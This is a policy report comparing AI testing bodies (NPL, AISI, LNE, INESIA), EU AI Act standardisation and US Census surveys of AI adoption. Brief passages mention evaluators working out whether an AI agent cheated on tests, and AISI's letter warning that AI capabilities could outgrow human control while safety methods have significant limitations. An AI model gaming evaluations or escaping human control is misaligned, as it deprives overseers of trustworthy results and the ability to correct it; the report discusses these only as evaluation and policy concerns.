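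The advice on the mix of patients needs care. Adel and colleagues want training data to be balanced and also to represent the real population, but often they cannot be both. Suppose, to keep it simple, that a developer trains the program on equal numbers of ill and healthy people, and that a certain pattern is four times as common in the scans of the ill. The program will learn that a patient with the pattern has an 80% chance of being ill. In a clinic where only one patient in five is ill, the correct figure is

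(4 × 0.2) / (4 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) = 50%

A tester should therefore check the program's stated probabilities on the clinic's own mix of patients.

The report is advice for developers and sets no pass mark, so a hospital could not use it to choose between two products. For that, the centre's protocols would have to specify the test scans, the metric and the method for calculating uncertainty.

NPL can be more confident in its AI work when a physical reference exists. Thermocouples, which measure temperature through a voltage, drift when they get very hot. NPL designed one with a small piece of metal inside that melts at a known temperature. The reading stays level while the metal melts. If the metal melts at 1,085°C and the thermocouple shows 1,081°C, it is reading four degrees low and can be corrected. People used to find the start of the level stretch by eye. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence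 in the Context of Metrology* (Adel, Bilson and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine-learning program that finds it automatically and estimates the uncertainty in its result. The model has only a few parameters, each of which an engineer can interpret.

Germany's metrology institute, the PTB, has a comparable reference for software. Factories measure parts by touching them at many points and having a program fit, say, a cylinder to the points. The PTB supplies sets of points for which it has calculated the right answer very precisely. The software maker runs the program on them and returns the results, and the PTB certifies the program if the results match its answers closely enough. This works because a given set of points has one best-fitting cylinder. The reference for a brain scan is a doctor's diagnosis, which may be wrong. For many questions put to a frontier model, experts would not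 agree on a reference answer.

### AISI's money, staff and access

AISI's annual budget of $80–90 million is more than 20 times what the Centre for AI Measurement receives in a year. By March 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the department's annual report (DSIT, 2026). In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which is over 11 times the value of the centre's four-year contract. Some of that money is for developing technical standards, which is closer to the usual work of NPL and the British Standards Institution.

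Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has attracted good researchers even though it pays less than private companies, and that its tests of unreleased models have found dozens of vulnerabilities. In June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations to have had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

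The best public evidence of AISI's skill is that OpenAI's and Anthropic's model reports credit it with finding weaknesses. Companies gain some credibility by naming a government tester, but they have little reason to invent faults in their own products. The reports are still selective, since each company decides what to include.

According to a ministerial letter, *Letter AI Security Institute*, AISI would not work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious risks. The department planned to deal with bias through other programmes, including its work on AI assurance. NPL has more experience with bias, having measured it in police face recognition.

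AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access returned after 17 days. A foreign government had interrupted AISI's main work with a request, and a bigger budget would not have prevented it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest it build up Britain's private testing firms, for instance by making Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, the industry's common tool. AISI could also help set requirements for firms that test AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service could certify those that meet them. They think no other public body is better placed than AISI to support these firms. But NPL's contract already covers much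 of that support, and it has long experience of measurement procedures that many laboratories can follow. AISI could supply the software and knowledge of threats, and NPL could work out how closely two firms' results should agree.

### LNE's campaigns, laboratory and certificates

The LNE has evaluated AI systems since about 2008, often in campaigns like NIST's. In one of these campaigns, REPERE, research groups used programs to identify who was speaking and who was visible in French television news and debates. France's defence procurement agency and its national research agency backed the project, and the LNE scored the systems.

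Human annotators listed the people present at selected moments, and the LNE compared each system's list with theirs:

error rate = (wrong names + missed people + false alarms) / people actually present

Suppose the annotators recorded 20 appearances. A system names 14 correctly, gives the wrong name for three, misses three and reports one person who was not there. Its error rate is 7/20, or 35%.

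PERCOL, a group of four French laboratories, came first in the final evaluation in 2014. Its system combined voices and faces with the names in on-screen captions and clues such as the studio layout. The evaluation was a fair test of the task as set, but news programmes label their guests, so a method that relies on captions would do much worse on home videos or surveillance footage.

The LNE later built a laboratory called LEIA to test AI that acts in the physical world, such as robots. The laboratory can run a robot's software in simulation or place a real robot in front of projected scenes. Testers can then repeat a rare and dangerous event, such as a child running in front of a machine, as often as needed and vary the light or the speed each time. But a robot may react differently to a simulated child than to a real one, so the LNE has to compare some simulated results with physical trials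 before anyone can rely on the rest.

In 2021 the LNE also began certifying how companies develop AI. Its auditors examine whether a company has sound procedures for designing, developing and evaluating its systems and for maintaining them in use. NPL thinks metrology institutes should probably leave this kind of conformity assessment to others. A process certificate is practical because it can remain valid when the company updates a model. But it does not show how accurate a particular product is, since a company can follow good procedures and still sell a mediocre system if it documents the shortcomings honestly.

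### Do fees compromise the tester?

The LNE is a public institution, but it also sells tests and certificates to industry. A company that pays for a certificate wants to pass, and if it fails it can take its next product to another certifier. This hardly mattered in REPERE, because public money paid for the campaign and the LNE gained nothing by favouring an entrant. In its certification work, the applicant pays, and the LNE also wrote the requirements for its AI certificate, so making them stricter could drive customers away.

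The international standard for certifiers, ISO/IEC 17065, contains several safeguards:

- A certifier may not certify a product or process that it designed or gave advice on.
- The people who decide on a certificate must not be those who carried out the evaluation.
- The certifier must have a mechanism, usually a committee of outside interests, that watches over its impartiality.

National accreditation bodies, such as COFRAC in France, check certifiers against this standard. Accreditation covers particular schemes, so a buyer should ask whether it includes the AI certificate or only the certifier's other work.

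The LNE's size also protects it from pressure to please clients. It tests products as different as medical devices and packaging, so it can afford to lose an AI client, while a small auditing firm with ten equally paying clients would lose a tenth of its income. However, an LNE manager with a sales target for AI certificates could feel the same pressure as the small firm.

None of these safeguards lets outsiders see how strict a certifier is. Certifiers usually publish the names of successful applicants and keep refusals confidential. If one certifier approves 98 of 100 applicants and another approves 60, the public sees only the two lists of successful applicants. The LNE could publish the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals each year without naming the applicants.

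Public money can also create conflicts. When the police paid NPL to test face recognition, the results took more than a year to reach the public. The Centre for AI Measurement could have another problem, because it is to help companies develop assurance products while NPL also wants to sell evaluations. If it tested a product it had helped to improve, it would be judging its own advice. NPL could avoid this by applying the certifiers' rule and keeping the advisers away from the test.

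AISI depends on developers' goodwill rather than their fees, and they can withdraw goodwill more easily than they can a signed contract. Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic are also to give a new government laboratory for AI and biosecurity up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from AISI, and there is no evidence that the credits have influenced a test. But the government now receives a large benefit from two companies whose models it examines, and it should publish the terms.

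### How INESIA joins the French bodies

France announced INESIA, its national institute for evaluating and securing AI, in January 2025. Its four members are the LNE, the computer science research institute Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government unit of data specialists that supports regulators. The prime minister's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry jointly steer INESIA. The members keep their own staff and legal status.

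The arrangement combines skills that no single member has. To examine an AI agent that could attack a hospital's network, ANSSI could describe realistic attacks, Inria could study why the model behaves as it does, and the LNE could design a repeatable test with a stated uncertainty. France also avoided moving staff or passing a law. But each member has its own priorities and budget, so an urgent test may have to wait until several managers agree to lend people.

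INESIA did not publish its first work until 7 December 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article describes France as far behind the United States and China in building models and hoping to gain influence through safety. INESIA has also presented research on how AI affects the security of critical information systems, as ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* reports.

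More research money is coming through the members. In October, Inria launched a €13.5 million programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). That is slightly more than the British government is paying for the Centre for AI Measurement, and far less than it spends on AISI.

### A separate unit or a shared one

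AISI, Britain's separate unit, has been much faster. Together with CAISI, it published an assessment of Kimi K3 days before the deadline for releasing the model's weights. A metrology institute that first consults on which problem to measure could not work that quickly, though its methods may last longer.

AISI continued to work quickly through a reorganisation. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished DSIT and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office (*Machinery of Government changes*). Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such changes take about 12 months, or "three generations of frontier AI models" (Computer Weekly, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*). AISI still issued technical guidance in October on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation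 gaps*).

Judging by France's public record, AISI also has more staff who understand frontier models than France does. France's advantage is that its statisticians and cybersecurity experts belong to the same institute. In Britain they work in separate organisations, which since July have reported to different parts of government. AISI answers to the centre of government, while most of DSIT's science work went to the business department, which supplied the government's keynote speaker at the launch of NPL's centre. Regular joint tests would be a better remedy than an occasional shared panel. For example, NPL could repeat one of AISI's evaluations of an open model and publish how far the two results differed.

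Neither country is especially open. AISI gives away its Inspect software, so anyone can examine how it works, but much of its testing of unreleased models is confidential. Parliament's Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director in September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Developers can restrict private evaluators too. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the MP Liam Byrne told Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that one evaluator published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. INESIA has published too little for a fair comparison.

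AISI has by far the most influence. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. It was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could grow beyond people's ability to control them. It added that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and published it. He then proposed four principles for international talks, including checks by independent experts, who might be based inside the companies.

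A metrology institute would probably not have written that letter, because the letter's central claim is a forecast, and no one can attach a measurement uncertainty to it. A prime minister needs such judgements, and AISI was candid about its doubts. But a tester that advises the prime minister on what to fear also gains an interest in being proved right. NPL has no such interest, which is a good reason to have it check some of AISI's measurements.

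The LNE's influence is commercial. Companies apply for its certificate because they think customers will value it, so they have a reason to open their files to the auditors. AISI has nothing comparable to offer a developer whose models already sell well. If the developer stops cooperating, AISI can still test the public version, but only after its release.

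## European standards for the AI Act

Unlike the LNE's certificate, a harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act gives companies legal protection. The Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. It describes in broad terms what these systems must achieve, and the European Commission asks two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to supply the technical detail. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. Its experts come from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups.

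### How a private document gains legal force

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explained how the EU has made product law since 1985. The law contains only "essential requirements". The Commission formally asks the standards bodies to write standards, and they can refuse. If they accept, a committee writes a draft and opens it to public comment in a stage called the Enquiry, and the national standards bodies vote on it. Commission officials then compare the finished text with the law and, if they are satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

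From then on, the authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the law it covers. A company can ignore the standard, but it then has to show by other means that its product meets the law's requirements. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard even after the Commission has accepted it, and the Commission can then withdraw or restrict the reference.

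The Commission also considered ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, and found it unsuitable, partly because it defines risk differently from the AI Act. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, while ISO's management standards define it in relation to an organisation's own objectives. For example, a hiring program that wrongly rejects disabled applicants may pose a small risk to its maker's objectives but a large one to the applicants.

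### From Article 15 to a test

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but sets no numerical thresholds. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and the metric used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, which is broader than the percentage of correct answers. The standards must make developers "select, declare, and reliably measure" their metrics and levels. The request also allows, but doesn't require, the committee to set metrics and levels for particular kinds of system "where justified".

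JTC 21 first covered accuracy and robustness in a single draft, and comments on it closed on 6 January 2026, according to ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025), a page from Serbia's standards institute. JTC 21 later gave that draft's number to a standard on transparency. A separate project on accuracy began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* says the project covers terms, requirements and guidance and is "not specific to any particular sector". The resulting standard is therefore unlikely to set a minimum accuracy for particular uses such as exam marking or border control.

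Suppose a developer wants to test a program that screens job applications. It takes 2,000 old applications, of which experienced recruiters judged 400 suitable. The program accepts 372 of the suitable applicants and 320 of the 1,600 unsuitable ones. The developer could then declare any of these figures:

| Metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants accepted | 372 / 400 | 93% |
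| Correct decisions | (372 + 1,280) / 2,000 | 83% |
| Accepted applicants who are suitable | 372 / 692 | 54% |

A program that rejected everybody would be right 80% of the time, so the second metric is a poor choice here. An applicant cares most about the first, and a busy employer perhaps about the third.

If the developer chooses the first metric and declares a level of at least 90%, a result of 93% on 400 suitable applicants would support the claim, because the 95% interval is about 90.5% to 95.5%. With only 100 applicants, the interval would be about 88% to 98%, so the same result would not rule out a level below 90%. The overall figure can also hide a serious fault. If 50 of the 400 suitable applicants belonged to an ethnic minority, the program might have accepted 337 of the other 350 (96%) but only 35 of the 50 (70%).

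To test robustness, the developer could add typing errors to the same applications and change their layout. If the program then accepted only 340 of the suitable applicants, its score would drop from 93% to 85%. Neither Article 15 nor the request determines whether an eight-point drop is acceptable.

Other standards could help with test methods. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list from July, includes a published series of international standards on assessing the robustness of neural networks. It also lists projects on measuring the performance of classification systems and on evaluating computer vision and language processing. Two laboratories could use such standards to measure the same thing in the same way, but someone would still have to set the pass mark.

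There are good reasons for leaving the number open. An accuracy of 93% might be good for a program that sorts applications but dangerously low for one that stops a machine when a worker's hand gets too close, and a number that is demanding today may be trivial in three years. But a developer that chooses its own metric, test data and pass mark can make almost any product look accurate. A better compromise, which the request would allow, would be to fix the metric and the test for each kind of product and let developers compete on the score, as they do in NIST's face recognition tests.

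### The clause on metrology

Article 15(2) seems to give metrology institutes a role in this work. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, "as appropriate", in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. The wording is weak and has had little visible result. The Commission's 2025 request assigns work under paragraphs 1, 3, 4 and 5 of Article 15 but doesn't mention paragraph 2 or metrology institutes. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it relied on its AI Office and Joint Research Centre to review the drafts.

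*Metrological AI Reliability Verification* (Zeuner and Couvreur, 2025) proposes a scheme for testing AI that takes part in measurement, for example by calibrating instruments. Zeuner and Couvreur work at METAS, the metrology institute of Switzerland, which is not in the EU. At each of five stages in the system's life, a tester examines its operating environment, its behaviour and the competence of its users, for a total of 15 steps. Zeuner and Couvreur compare changes in an AI system's behaviour to the drift of an instrument, which needs regular checks. They also suggest that whoever pays for a test should bring a list of requirements instead of waiting for a standard.

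The scheme is still under development. It has the same gap as Article 15 because it lets manufacturers specify how they interpret the required properties. The institutes could contribute more by holding sequestered test sets for common high-risk uses. NPL's photographs of 401 volunteers already serve this purpose for police face recognition.

### Missed deadlines and one finished standard

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the Act was law, with a deadline of April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The deadline printed in the replacement request of 23 June 2025 is 31 August 2025, only ten weeks later, though August 2026 also circulated as the new date.

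That autumn the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC's technical work took emergency measures. These included a pause on new projects and the use of small drafting groups, according to *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The board also decided to skip the final vote, known as the Formal Vote, on any delayed standard that did well in the Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this measure as "exceptional and temporary". According to the update, comments from the Enquiry would have to wait for the standard's next version. By December JTC 21 had also set strict time limits for dealing with comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025).

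The table shows the latest recorded step in each of the ten areas of the request.

| Area | Standard | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published July 2026, harmonised October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft sent out for the Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Draft sent out for the Enquiry, May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development, July 2026 |
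| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development, July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project begun, August 2026 |
| Robustness | Previously combined with accuracy | No separate part listed, July 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development, July 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | In development, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development, July 2026 |

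The dates for risk management and logging come from CEN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, and most of the others come from Portail Qualité. The one finished standard, EN 18286, had a formal vote after all, which closed on 11 June 2026, according to the iTeh catalogue. EN 18286 took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The Commission announced this five days later, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

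The committee first finished EN 18286, the part of its work that needed the least measurement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything". It covers how a company organises its development, documentation and controls. These practices are useful, but like the LNE's process certificate, they do not show how accurate a particular product is.

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, came into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that the Act will take full effect only in 2028.

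The delay spared companies from having to comply without standards, but it also left job applicants and others without the Act's protection for another 16 months. The Commission had an alternative under Article 41, which lets it write its own "common specifications" with much the same legal effect as harmonised standards. It told the Ombudsman in February that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead.

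### Slow by design

A European standard takes six years on average, and the Commission proposed in October 2026 to reduce this to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). EN 18286 took a little over three years from the first request, which is fast for a European standard, so the legislators share the blame for the delay. They had allowed a transition of two or three years, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, and in that time a new committee had to write standards for a technology that was still changing.

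The procedure is slow because the committee seeks consensus, which means trying to resolve serious objections instead of outvoting them. National bodies also need time to consult companies and campaign groups at home, and translation adds more. These steps matter because a harmonised standard gives companies legal protection, so a mistake in one could protect a faulty product until someone revised the standard or objected successfully. But Zeuner and Couvreur point out that a software product's whole cycle takes only a fraction of the time needed for a standard. A developer may therefore have replaced a system before everyone agrees on how to test it.

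Under CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, some of the emergency approach will become permanent. From the last quarter of 2026, Formal Votes will last four weeks. From early 2027, working groups will be able to start drafting while members are still voting on whether to approve the project, and standards will normally be published straight after a positive Enquiry. A Formal Vote will be necessary only if the committee makes technical changes after the Enquiry.

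The permanent version is better than the emergency one because the committee has to consider all the comments before publication. But it also gives the committee a reason to avoid technical changes, since each one could bring back the vote. A small organisation that first sees the text at the Enquiry may find it harder to get anything changed.

### Who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of meetings, and to make consultants disclose their clients. Under the code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal who else took part or whom those people work for. The committee's internal website shows which national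 body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer.

The Commission replied that the work needs people who know the industry, and that companies are the main users of the standards. It cited a survey by JTC 21's own task group, in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. But the Commission has no official figures, and an independent consultant may have a technology company as a client. Headcounts are also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay several engineers to attend every meeting for years, while a charity may have one person covering ten drafts.

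The EU funds some counterweight through four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for their work on standards in every field. They have some influence in JTC 21, where the small-business organisation leads the working group that wrote EN 18286 and a trade unionist chairs the task group on inclusiveness.

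The Commission refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, because experts would have to declare that they had no conflict of interest, which would prevent AI developers from taking part. This is a good reason to let developers participate, but it hardly justifies withholding who they are. After NIST's failure with the random-number generator, one of its reviewers recommended recording what participants with conflicts of interest had contributed. JTC 21 could do the same without excluding any developers.

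The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. Her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions, which gave the campaigners some support for their demands.

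### Engineers and fundamental rights

The screening program shows why some people object to leaving such standards to engineers. A committee can specify how to measure the gap between 96% and 70%, but how large a gap employers may tolerate is a question about discrimination, which most engineers have no special competence to answer. The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, argues in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards must remain technical tools and must not regulate workers' rights or working conditions.

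The Commission replies that several safeguards exist. Its request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise on fundamental rights, and groups such as Equinet, a network of equality bodies, take part in the work. Anyone can comment during the Enquiry, and elected governments and the Parliament can object to the result. Commission officials also attend meetings to explain the law, but they do not write the standards.

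These safeguards work best when the law is precise enough for officials to notice that a standard contradicts it. They are much weaker when the law uses a word like "appropriate", because almost any figure could be compatible with it. If the committee declines to set a figure because it considers the choice political, each developer will choose its own, probably with less scrutiny. It would be better for legislators or equality bodies to set the largest acceptable difference between groups for uses such as hiring, and for the committee to write the test that checks whether a system stays within that limit.

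### Paying to read the law

Standards bodies finance much of their work by selling copies of their standards. This practice became harder to defend in March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case brought by the campaign group Public.Resource.Org. The court held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards on request, but only once their references are in the Official Journal. EN 18286 reached that stage in October 2026, but the other AI drafts have not. The Commission argues that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted that the court had not decided whether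 the public interest also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

Access on request is still inconvenient for a small company, and CEN and CENELEC still restrict copying. If sales stopped, somebody else would have to pay for the editing, translation and meetings. Public funding seems the fairest solution for standards that support EU law, since legislators chose to rely on them. Public funding would also weaken the commercial argument for keeping drafts secret.

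### Why general-purpose models got a code of practice

The Commission's request covers high-risk systems and leaves out general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The Act's duties for developers of these models began on 2 August 2025, a year after it came into force, which was too soon for a harmonised standard to be ready. The Act therefore provided for a code of practice. Independent experts wrote it in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. The Commission has endorsed the code, according to its *General FAQ*.

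A developer that signs the code can use it to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but does not get the presumption of conformity that such a standard would give. The experts worked faster than JTC 21 partly because they didn't need the agreement of national standards bodies. They were also more open, publishing successive drafts that anybody could read for free.

The subject was also less suitable for a standard. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC describes the "state of the art" as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not include experimental research. Much frontier model testing is still experimental, and AISI and CAISI are still working out how to tell whether an agent cheated. If a method took three years to standardise, it might be designed for models that nobody uses any more.

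The code also leaves the most important numbers to developers. Those with the most capable models define their own levels of risk and decide which are acceptable, then explain their reasoning to the Commission's AI Office. This may be unavoidable while the science is immature, but it requires officials who can judge whether that reasoning is sound or merely convenient for the developer.

### Zero drafts, and whether standards work

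CEN and CENELEC have saved time mainly on votes and translation. NIST tries to save it at the start with zero drafts, such as the one on testing AI, because committees often spend months agreeing on an outline. Zero drafts also give people who can't commit to years of committee meetings an early chance to influence the text. However, a zero draft doesn't settle disagreements that people have only postponed. NIST also has an easier task than JTC 21, because American AI standards are voluntary. NIST can therefore leave out a contested requirement, whereas JTC 21 has to cover what the AI Act requires.

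Neither approach is worth much if the resulting standards don't improve anything. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, published by NIST in January 2026, the economist Julia Lane notes that there is no shared method for measuring how AI standards affect innovation or trust (Lane, 2026). She suggests starting with a "theory of change", which sets out how the work is supposed to lead to the result. For EN 18286, the theory would be that experts write the standard, companies change their procedures, their systems make fewer mistakes, and fewer people suffer harm. An evaluator can then look for evidence at each step. If few companies adopt a standard, for instance, they may not have heard of it or it may not suit them, and these problems need different remedies.

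The hardest part is estimating what would have happened without the standard. Lane recommends a comparison group and measurements from before and after. Suppose companies that adopt EN 18286 reduce their wrongful rejections of job applicants from 10% to 6%, while similar companies that don't adopt it go from 12% to 10%. The adopters improved by two points more, and the standard might account for that difference. This holds only if both groups would otherwise have improved equally, which is doubtful because careful companies may adopt standards first. A randomised trial would avoid this problem, but Lane warns that trials can be extremely expensive, while evaluations based on existing data can be quite cheap.

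The Digital Omnibus has unintentionally made such a study easier by delaying the duties until December 2027, which gives evaluators more time to record how often hiring systems make mistakes before then. Developers would need to report the same metric in the same way, which the unfinished accuracy standard could require.

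## How statistics offices count the use of AI

Anyone studying whether a European standard improves hiring software would first need to know how many employers use such software. The answer depends heavily on how a survey asks the question. In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, Goldschlag compares estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025, which range from 9% to 78%.

### The Census Bureau's survey

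The most frequent official figures come from the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). Each year the bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and splits them into six panels of about 200,000. It contacts a different panel every two weeks, so each firm gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks. According to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the sample covers employers of every size but leaves out self-employed people with no staff, farms, railways, religious organisations, public administration and a few other groups.

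Answering the survey is voluntary, and most firms don't respond. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports a response rate of about 10% for the rounds from November 2025 to February 2026, when some 117,000 businesses replied. A single round brings in about 20,000 answers, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026). With that many answers, the random sampling error on a result of 25% is only about ±0.6 percentage points, or slightly more after weighting.

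The 90% of firms that don't reply are a bigger worry. The bureau compensates by giving more weight to the firms that do. If one in ten small firms in Ohio replies, each reply counts for ten firms. The bureau makes this adjustment by state and size, then by industry and size. The weights can correct for a shortage of replies from restaurants, for example, but not for a difference in reply rates between restaurants that use AI and those that don't. If 12% of firms that use AI replied but only 10% of other firms did, a true usage rate of 15.5% would appear as 18%. The bias could also make the estimate too low, and the bureau warns that its standard errors don't include it.

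### One question, three wordings

From September 2023, the U.S. Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". A firm that used a chatbot only for its advertising or accounts could truthfully answer no. The bureau chose the narrow wording to leave out simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. On 17 November 2025, it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions".

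The table shows the results under each wording. The later figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's compilation of the bureau's data.

| Two weeks ending | Wording | Firms using AI, % |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Producing goods or services | about 4 |
| Early 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 7 |
| September 2025 | Producing goods or services | about 10 |
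| 16 November 2025 | Any business function | 17.3 |
| 19 April 2026 | Any business function | 19.8 |
| 4 October 2026 | Any business function | 24.6 |
| 18 October 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 24.2 |
| 1 November 2026 | Any business function, "Super Intelligence" | 25.0 |

A government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks just before the first change, so the old and new series don't overlap. Real growth can explain only a small part of the jump from 10% to 17%, because under the old wording the rate had risen by 3.9 points in a year, or less than half a point in six weeks.

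Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms using AI varied between 17% and 20%. In the survey round that ended on 3 May, 37% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with less than 20% of those with four or fewer. The share was about 40% in the information industry and 14% in retail. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) calculated from the bureau's data that the average over six rounds had reached 40.7% for the largest firms by October. The average was lowest for firms with five to nine employees, at 21.1%, and was 23.3% for the smallest firms.

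The figures for large firms are less precise than the national rate. Large firms give about 2% of the answers, or some 440 a round, so a result of 12% has a margin of error of about ±3 points. In November 2025 The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the old question to estimate that the share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a point to 11%, with sharp falls at the largest businesses, and called demand "surprisingly flimsy". The one-point fall was weak evidence for a claim about the whole AI boom, because the estimate depended heavily on a few hundred large firms and on a question that left out most office work.

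The third wording followed from the White House's order of 29 September 2026 on terminology. Since 19 October the bureau has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". It also replaced the examples "machine learning" and "voice recognition" with uses such as "generative SI for marketing".

The question still formally covers the same technology. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines the new term as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence. But in the industry "superintelligence" usually means a system that surpasses human abilities, and a café owner who writes menus with a chatbot may not think of the chatbot that way.

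So far there is no sign of a large effect. The drop from 24.6% to 24.2% is well within the margin of error. A better comparison is with the same panel 12 weeks earlier, when 21.8% of its firms reported using AI. The panel's rate rose by 2.4 points despite the new wording, and the next panel's rose by 2.6 points. The name change could still have hidden some growth.

The bureau could have measured the effect by sending the old wording to half of a panel and the new wording to the other half. With about 10,000 answers to each, it would probably have detected any difference larger than 1.2 points. It could have done the same in November 2025. The bureau had little time for tests in 2026, because the new wording reached firms 20 days after the order. By contrast, the U.S. Census Bureau's *BTOS AI Supplement Nonsub* (2025) records that the White House budget office approved a longer set of AI questions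 in May 2025 only on condition that the bureau complete cognitive testing, in which interviewers check how people understand each question.

### Why other surveys find more

Some of the difference between surveys is arithmetic. Suppose an economy has 100 firms. Ninety have 5 staff each, and 15% of them use AI. Ten have 500 staff each, and 60% of them use AI. Then

firms using AI = 13.5 + 6 = 19.5 out of 100, or 19.5%

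workers in those firms = (13.5 × 5 + 6 × 500) / (90 × 5 + 10 × 500) = 3,067.5 / 5,450, or 56%

If 40% of the workers in those firms use AI themselves, about 23% of all workers use it. All three figures are correct. The first measures how many businesses have adopted AI, the second how many people work where it is used, and the third how many people use it.

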